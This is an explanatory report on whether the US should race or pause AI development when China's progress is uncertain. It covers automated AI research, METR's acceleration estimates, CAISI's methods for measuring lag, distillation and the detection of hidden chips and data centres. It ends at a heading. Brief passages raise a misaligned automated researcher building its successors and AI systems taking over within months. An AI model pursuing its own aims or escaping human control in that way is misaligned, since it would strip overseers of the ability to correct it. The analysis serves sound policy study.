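# Racing or pausing when a rival state's AI progress is uncertain

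## The decision a government faces and why a rival's progress matters

A government whose companies build the most advanced AI can try to speed them up by supplying chips and electricity, slow them down by restricting what they do, or let them choose their own pace. Which option makes sense depends partly on how close another state's developers are to the same capabilities, which the government cannot observe directly. The main case is the United States and China. A country's lead is the time a rival would need to match its current capability, usually given in months. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting less safety work in exchange. Restraint means slowing or pausing development to reduce risk.

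Suppose officials in Washington learn that an American company's AI now does much of the company's research. The system is well ahead of anything the company has released. Its engineers expect the next version to take less time to develop than the last one did, because the current version is helping to build it. The officials have to decide what to do about the project, and eventually one of them will ask how long China would need to reach the same point.

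### Automated AI research

AI developers improve their models by having ideas, writing code, running experiments and training a new model. In automated AI research, AI systems do a large part of that work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025 and that AI agents were handing hours of work to other agents. Code volume is weak evidence of research progress, since the extra code may be needlessly long or of little use. The end point of the trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that it was not inevitable.

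Speeding up overall AI progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated what it would take to double the pace. A model's capability depends on its training compute (computing power) multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If each had supplied half of past progress, and compute kept growing as before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers' labour is only one input to better algorithms, because testing ideas also takes compute. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra puts the present requirement at perhaps ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster.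 This is a rough figure from a simple model, though Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

In the same model, progress would slow back down if AI's contribution to research stopped growing, because the easy ideas would run out. If each new AI system adds enough research labour to make up for this, the pace holds or rises, and a company a few months ahead can widen its lead over one that still relies mostly on people.

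None of this requires the company to release its best model, which it can use for its own research while selling an older one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one jump in otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clear only when the chart includes internal models, which a developer uses but has not released.

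### What the officials could do

The government could leave the project alone, but the work would still speed up because the company has its own reasons to hurry. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic as telling prospective investors in October 2026 that it would lose to its rivals unless it "closed the loop" of AI building AI, and concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

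A government could help its AI developers by giving them more resources, such as chips, power or government data. Better protection against theft is a more unusual kind of help because it can preserve a lead without making the research any faster.

The government could slow the project, for instance by requiring outside tests before a new model starts work on its successor. It could also pause the project for a fixed time, such as three months, and spend that time on safety work. If the rival carries on as before, a three-month pause uses up three months of lead, and the company also gives up whatever it would have gained during the pause. These losses are easy to calculate, but it is hard to know how many months of lead there were to begin with.

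Finally, they could offer to slow or pause if the rival does the same. Neither side loses ground if both comply at the same time, but a side that secretly keeps working gains on the other, so the offer is worth little unless each can check what the other is doing. A government can combine these choices, for example by tightening security at the company while it negotiates, or by slowing only the riskiest research.

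### Haste and arriving second

One danger is a disaster, an accident with AI that harms every competitor, such as losing control of a system. Haste makes this more likely because developers in a hurry test less. Automated research adds a further problem because people understand less of the work as AI does more of it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic warned investors it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks companies are not on course to give an automated researcher aims that match their own. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, argue that using a misaligned researcher to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six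 to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

These are judgements about systems that do not exist yet, and nobody has measured the probability of such a disaster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July 2026 were low.

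The other danger is that the rival develops the technology first and could then use it for cyberattacks, weapons or economic pressure before anyone else could respond. Beijing has a similar fear. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and OpenAI's GPT as systems that could make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, according to ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026). A rival that wins by skimping on safety could also cause the disaster itself, so even someone who cares only about avoiding accidents might want the more careful side to stay ahead.

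Restraint reduces the first danger but increases the second unless the rival joins in. The increase depends on the size of the lead. If China would need twelve months to catch up, a three-month pause leaves a nine-month lead. If it would need only two, China moves ahead before the pause ends, and the extra safety work has gone into a system that is no longer the most advanced. Refusing to pause can also be a mistake. A government that has a twelve-month lead but believes it has only two months will accept a higher chance of disaster to protect a lead that would have survived the pause.

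### Three things people call "the lead"

Much of the confusion about how far behind a rival is comes from using one word for different quantities.

The gap between released models is the easiest to measure, since anyone can test them, but it depends on when companies release them. ABC News reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by September, after American companies had released newer models.

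The gap between internal models matters more for automated research, because a company can use its best internal model to help develop the next one. Outsiders rarely see these models, and a government may know little about those on either side.

A government must also consider how much time a rival would need after stealing or copying the work. A rival that stole only the training recipe would still have to train the model, while one that stole the weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, could skip that step. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained an automated researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe and might get the weights. A rival can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The United States has accused Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. Because distillation requires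 those outputs, released models are more exposed to it than internal ones.

A made-up example shows how far apart these numbers can be. One point of capability is what the rival gains in a month at its present pace. The leading country's best released model is at 30 points and its best internal model is at 38, while the rival's are at 22 and 26. If the rival stole the leader's weights, it would need two months to get the model running.

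| Situation | Gap between released models | Gap between internal models | Time needed after stealing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 8 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| The rival's hidden model is really at 35 | 8 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Six months later, the leader's internal research having run at twice the rival's pace | 8 months | 18 months | 2 months |

The last row assumes that both countries keep improving their released models at the old pace. Someone watching only those models would report an eight-month lead in all three situations. In the second, a four-month pause would let the rival overtake the leader. In the third, the leader could pause for a year and still be ahead, provided nobody stole anything.

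The advice changes again in the column on theft. If the rival can steal the weights whenever it likes, six months of faster research add six months to the internal gap but don't lengthen the time the rival needs to catch up. The leader would have taken the extra risk of rushing and given the rival a better model. Spending on security might then do more for the lead than spending on speed. The two-month figure is only an assumption, though, and a rival short of chips might need much longer to make good use of the stolen weights.

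### How much a government knows about its own side

The imaginary officials have real counterparts at METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear answers, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The staff would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

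The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores on a single scale. METR found scores on this index rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

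If a rival moved at Anthropic's old pace and copied nothing, Anthropic would add about four months to its lead in a year at 1.3 times that pace, twelve months at twice the pace, and twenty-four at three times. Uncertainty about Anthropic's speed therefore makes its lead after one year uncertain by about twenty months, not counting any uncertainty about China's progress.

Most of the evidence is not public. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, saying that rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster. That worry is fair, since data on why research is speeding up could help a competitor do the same, but it doesn't justify withholding the data from officials who can keep it secret. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) points out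 that what is known about the technology and its risks has come mainly from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

Full access would help, but it would not settle the matter, because the people inside are unsure too. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it. Anthropic's public August report said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version conceded that the true figure might plausibly exceed two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and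 colleagues, 2026) found that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as a formal threshold, which is met when a year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace and automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the change. The company can meet the threshold by observing such a doubling or by expecting one. On 2 November it admitted in an amendment to its stock-market filing that it had in the past missed a significant acceleration until after the fact. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. On 10 November, as Zinner reports, it stated in a further amendment that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall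 rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The amendment does not specify which future models it means, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

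## How far behind published Chinese models are

By December 2026 most published estimates put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, though some put the gap at a few weeks and others at nine months. Nearly all these estimates compare released models. Leading Chinese developers often publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while the best American models are mostly closed.

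### Turning test scores into months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, has published a detailed method for measuring the lag. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, CAISI (2026) treats AI models as students and test tasks as exam questions. It borrows from item response theory, a technique for comparing students that also works out how hard each question is. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is a logistic function of the difference:

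p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and the probability rises towards 100% as ability increases. Nobody can observe ability (θ) or difficulty (δ) directly, so CAISI runs many models on many tasks and finds the values that best fit all the results. The May figures come from 35 models and 16 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), with equal weight for each of five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

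The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets its scale so that a 200-point difference triples the odds.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each give or take 28 points. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 to 1, which means it succeeds about 93% of the time.

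To convert points to months, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. For each country, it keeps only the models that beat everything the country had released before and fits a straight line through them. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, or how long ago American models reached the ability that Chinese models have now. In May it was about eight months. Comparing individual models gives the same answer, since DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

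DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller lag. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them are not public. On PortBench, where a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a non-public set of abstract puzzles, the scores were 46% and 79%.

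CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, performed similarly overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similarly on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By release date, it was six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. China may have gained two months on the United States between the two reports, but the tests also changed. The July report lists no abstract-reasoning benchmark, and abstract reasoning was one of DeepSeek's weakest areas.

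### Other estimates

The research group Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Capabilities Index. It found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected such a strong Chinese model until early 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" (Flanders-China, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the US lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", but also quoted Fedasiuk as doubting that "anybody truly knows what's going on". Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba,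 which had just released a strong model of its own.

A week after the announcement, the British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and asked for working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control, the most serious outcome, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did not gain it in any.

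These results make it hard to believe that China had caught up in cyber, but they don't establish how far behind it was overall. The testers covered only cyber tasks, could run only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and did not estimate the lag in months.

The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3 was 1.5 to 3 months behind the US frontier on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 4 to 6 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's index. Both estimates were for the same model on the same day, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of index.

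Other figures are people's judgements. The national security policy heads of Anthropic and OpenAI gave theirs in the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, spoke at a Harvard forum in October, which The Harvard Crimson covered in *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on US technological competitiveness, agreed there that America was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a wide range in a report that the Chinese website Huxiu published in translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave one of the lowest figures in China Daily's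 *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The newest source, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), warns that the gap may widen and cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

| When | Source | Basis | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
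| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, trend lines | 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, nearest American model | 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 on two indexes | 1.5 to 3 months, or 4 to 6 |
| Summer 2026 | Freeman Spogli Institute | Judgement of Anthropic's policy head | 6 to 9 months |
| Summer 2026 | Freeman Spogli Institute | Judgement of OpenAI's policy head | About 6 months |
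| 2026 | Huxiu | CNAS report | 3 to 12 months |
| October 2026 | The Harvard Crimson | Sullivan's judgement | About 6 months |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Zhang's judgement | 2 to 3 months |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Possible future gap | Up to 9 months |

### Why the figures disagree

Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model at the time, on 19 of them. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (carrying out a task over many steps). None covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and none was a serious mathematics test. When Epoch AI ran Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

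Two tests of the same skill can also rank models differently. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the company's figures for GLM-5.3, which it released in August. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. An official who saw only the CyberGym scores would conclude that China had caught up.

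Developers can also train a model on problems similar to those in a public test or, by accident or design, on the test itself. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that Z.ai probably cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because the scores directly affect its share price. Z.ai went public in January 2026, and by mid-July its market value had risen from $7 billion to about $65 billion, according to CAISI. Private tests are harder to train for. On the private test PortBench, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 well below Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had reported higher scores for it than for the newer Opus 4.7 on standard coding benchmarks.

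Some of the smallest gaps are given as percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence, a market research group, put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and at about 3% by October. Converting any of these figures into months requires knowing how quickly scores on the same test have been rising.

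The gap between percentage scores also shrinks when a test becomes too easy, which researchers call saturation. The next table applies CAISI's formula to single tasks of different difficulty, with a 460-point gap in ability in every row.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro solves the task | GPT-5.5 solves it | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 97% of the time | 99.8% | 3 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 10% | 58% | 48 |
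| 1% | 11% | 10 |

Models that CAISI places many months apart would score almost the same on a test made up of tasks like those in the top row. School mathematics competitions are now tests of this kind. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one of them and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 95.0%. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2. A fall from 9% to 3% could therefore mean that Chinese models are catching up, or that American models have little room left to improve on those tests.

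The measured lag also depends on the date of the measurement, as Kimi K3's slide down the rankings showed. Commentators tend to write about the lag just after a strong Chinese model comes out, so the estimates that get the most attention are probably somewhat low.

### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, its parent body, NIST, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report was clear that "American AI dominates". That is a good reason to check CAISI's work, and outsiders can check much of it. Anyone with enough hardware can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and rerun the public benchmarks. CAISI has also published findings that are less favorable to American developers, such as the four-month lag in cyber. Its eight-month figure is higher than most estimates but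 within the range that Epoch AI found.

Outsiders cannot check the private tests. CAISI has promised a fuller description of PortBench, but it can't publish the test itself and still keep it out of training data. The private tests don't account for the whole gap, though. On a public set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek 32%, although CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample of the tasks.

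A more technical objection is that one number cannot describe a model whose skills are uneven. In CAISI's evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 93.1 to GPT-5's 91.8 on one mathematics test, but 40.0 to GPT-5's 73.5 on a hacking test. Any overall score for such a model depends on how much weight each field gets. CAISI gives a partly practical answer. It chose the simplest version of item response theory because that version predicts results well, and in July it fitted a separate scale for cyber.

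The single number predicts scores on some benchmarks badly. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, DeepSeek solved 74% of the tasks. If the tasks were all equally hard, a 460-point advantage would have taken GPT-5.5 to about 97%, but it scored 81%. Some of the shortfall is because real benchmarks mix easy tasks with nearly impossible ones. Success on some tests may also depend less on general ability. Epoch's index allows for this by giving each benchmark a slope, which measures how sharply scores respond to ability, but CAISI's version omits these slopes.

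The test conditions also affect the scores. CAISI runs every model in the same agent software, with the same limits on how much text it can process. This treats the models equally but may handicap one whose developer tuned it for different software. On mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. CAISI also reproduced the developers' own results on a science benchmark, so it probably did not make a basic error in running the Chinese models.

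Random error affects the estimated lag less than the choice of benchmarks does. If American models took eight months to climb from about 800 to 1260, they gained nearly 60 points a month, so a 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks. Using a different list of benchmarks can shift the estimate by several months.

### Months and capability

CAISI's lag is the time since American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A government considering a pause needs to know the lead, which is the time Chinese models will take to become as good as American models are now. The two differ whenever the countries improve at different speeds. Suppose the leader is eight points ahead on some index and has been gaining 14 points a year. It passed the rival's present level about seven months ago. If the rival gains ten points a year, it will need nearly ten months to reach the leader's present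 level.

scaling01 made this forecast for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected users in April 2026. On the trend in July, Chinese models would match its estimated score in March 2027. That is 11 months after its release and almost eight after Kimi K3's, while the same trend lines gave a backward-looking lag of six months. The forecast assumes that Chinese models keep improving at the same pace, and its 90% range runs from late December 2026 to the middle of June 2027.

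The release of GLM-5.3 has since allowed a partial check of the overall trend. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that GLM-5.3, which came out about four months later, could do this too. A Chinese developer therefore reached this important capability well before the overall trend implied, though its model still trailed the best American ones, which had improved in the meantime. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, a record for an openly available model but still behind the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

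A month of lag also represents more capability than it used to. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two years before. It also found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An eight-month lag is about nine points at that pace, but would be less than five at half the pace.

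The lag in months can shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. In more recent data, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, but by eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points is about seven months of progress, the same as China's average lag in the earlier period. The comparison is rough because open-weight and Chinese models are overlapping groups, but someone who looked only at the lag in months would think the trailing models had gained a lot of ground.

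All these figures also leave out internal models. Staff at Anthropic had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. A forum post from the spring, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, compared released models and found a gap of under two months. One estimate in that discussion put the gap at about six months if Mythos Preview is counted from February.

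### Distillation

Many American officials and companies attribute the short lag to distillation, in which a Chinese developer refines its model on answers from a stronger one, such as Claude or GPT. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. It still has to train a large model first, which takes a great deal of compute.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere do distil their own models, but the dispute is about copying a competitor's model without permission,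 which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid.

How much distillation helps is uncertain. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's policy head, said in the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast that America's lead would be closer to 18 months without it. If so, distillation has saved Chinese developers nine to twelve months. Chhabra did not explain how Anthropic reached this figure, and the company competes with the developers it accuses. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's policy head, thought that distillation had helped China's researchers but that they would have built very capable models anyway. Baker also noted that each American company can see only what happens on its own service. In Reuters' reporting, an unnamed US official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

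scaling01 found that leading Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would following a leader that has already shown which approaches work, or training aimed at the tests in the index. The public data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

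Which explanation is right matters a great deal to a government considering a pause. A developer that depends on distillation needs a better model to copy, so it can stay six months behind for years and still be unable to take the lead. Its progress would slow once it had learned what it could from the available models. Chhabra made a version of this argument, saying that distillation "doesn't take you right up to the frontier". If that is right, the published lag makes China look closer to taking the lead than it is.

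Kimi K3's results fit this account only in part. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattacks. American companies restrict such work in the versions they sell, so there may have been little to copy. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did much better a month later, which suggests either that Z.ai found another way to teach its model the skill or that the restrictions didn't block everything. In the first days after its release, Kimi K3 also beat every American model in a public contest at building web pages and matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Copying alone would not easily explain how a developer matched the leaders at this second skill, which speeds up AI research.

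## Estimating what a rival keeps hidden

Outsiders cannot test a developer's internal models, so an intelligence service has to infer how good they are from other evidence. It can look for the chips used to train the models, the buildings and power supplies those chips need, and the researchers. Chips and large buildings are fairly easy to find, but research ideas are much harder to detect. Direct evidence about a hidden model usually comes from someone who has used it or from the developer's own records.

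### Chips, data centres and power

Analysts usually start by counting chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, so an analyst can compare the number produced with the number sold to known buyers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses counts from Epoch AI. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would leave about a million chips unexplained, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. The limit is loose, because if all of that million were in China, the country would have almost twice as many chips as the public count shows.

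Some of the missing chips may have been smuggled. US authorities have hidden location trackers in some server shipments to catch illegal diversions to China, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. In October 2024 TSMC stopped supplying one Chinese customer while it investigated how a chip it had made ended up in a Huawei product, Fortune (2025) reported. China also makes its own chips. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Huawei expected to produce 750,000 of its latest AI chips this year, though a high share of the advanced chips made in Chinese factories are still defective. Chan added that Chinese developers use computing power abroad, which a count of chips inside China would miss.

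The next step is to locate the chips. They turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment often reveals a data centre. The table uses the H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts treat as a standard unit, and draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

| Size of site | Power | What a satellite might show | Data centres at least this large worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd on so small a building | 335 to 1,325 |
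| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can find most sites with 10,000 or more H100s if nobody is hiding them. If a state hides its sites, one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape notice. The 10,000 figure is based on one study that used public information, and intelligence services may be able to do better.

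A large secret site would still need a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which should show up in power grid data. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much, however, so a determined state could generate the power off the grid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that underwater data centres would also be hard to find. But a data centre contains many specialised parts besides chips, and their suppliers keep records.

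Even a complete map of data centres would leave much unknown. Companies often rent computing power, sometimes under secret contracts, so analysts "may still be in the dark about who uses it", as Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A data centre also looks the same from above whether its chips are serving customers or training a secret model. And a developer may not need one big site. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes a Google DeepMind method for training a model across several distant data centres with about a hundredth of the usual network capacity.

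### People and papers

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers AI research harder to detect than past nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. But probably only tens of thousands of people worldwide can advance the field, and a secret project would have to recruit some of them. An intelligence service could notice when well-known researchers change jobs, move to another city or stop publishing, and could check financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals. None of these signs means much by itself. Researchers may stop publishing, for example, because their company wants to protect trade secrets.

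A surprising amount of information about a rival's AI research is public. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, used Chinese-language websites, papers and official documents to describe about 30 organisations working towards more general AI. They also built a prototype "watchboard", a database of warning signs that analysts could update, and wrote that the United States had no such system for science and technology. They acknowledged that their search could have missed an important development in a provincial laboratory or one "hiding in plain sight".

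Human sources and intercepted communications can reveal what satellites cannot, such as the test scores of an unreleased model. They can also mislead, because an employee may know about only one part of a project or repeat what managers want people to believe. Even good access leaves a lot of doubt, as METR found at Anthropic.

Automated research will probably make this kind of intelligence scarcer. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. They also don't change employers or talk to friends. As AI does more of the work, fewer people will know enough about a project to be useful sources.

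### How much compute can rule out

An algorithm can be a few pages of code, and developing it may not take much equipment. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them on eight H100s or fewer, which fit in a single server. That probably understates the work involved, because published papers leave out most failed experiments. Ideas that succeed in small tests also often fail in large models, so a developer eventually needs more chips to find out which ones work. The hardware used to develop a typical innovation has been doubling every year. On that trend, it would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028, which would still be hard to spot.

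Training a finished model takes a lot of computation, so chip counts can put an upper bound on what a rival could have built. A cluster can perform only so many operations in three months, so it can't train a model that needs more than that in the same period. But better algorithms loosen the bound by reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of about three each year.

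Suppose an intelligence service knows that a rival's largest cluster has 100,000 chips, and that training a model with some dangerous capability would take 900,000 chips for three months. The rival appears far short. But if training methods improve at the usual rate, the requirement falls to 300,000 chips after a year and 100,000 after two, and the rival can then train the model without buying more chips. If its researchers make a private breakthrough, it will get there sooner, and the service will not know that its estimate of the rival's limits is out of date.

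DeepSeek-V3 shows how far off such a calculation can be. DeepSeek reports in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that it trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives the total as 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. Llama 3.1, which performed no better, took 30.84 million hours on H100s. An analyst who used Meta's experience to judge what 2,048 chips could do in two months would have underestimated them by a factor of eleven. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, which cover only the training and not the earlier experiments. But if the figures are even roughly right, the cluster would have drawn less than 3 megawatts, and a satellite search for large data centres would have missed it.

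Compute estimates are still useful for a government worried about automated research. A rival can steal or rediscover an algorithm quickly, but it needs chips to run thousands of automated researchers and more chips to test their ideas. A severe chip shortage would limit how fast its research could progress, even with excellent algorithms.

### When a search finds nothing

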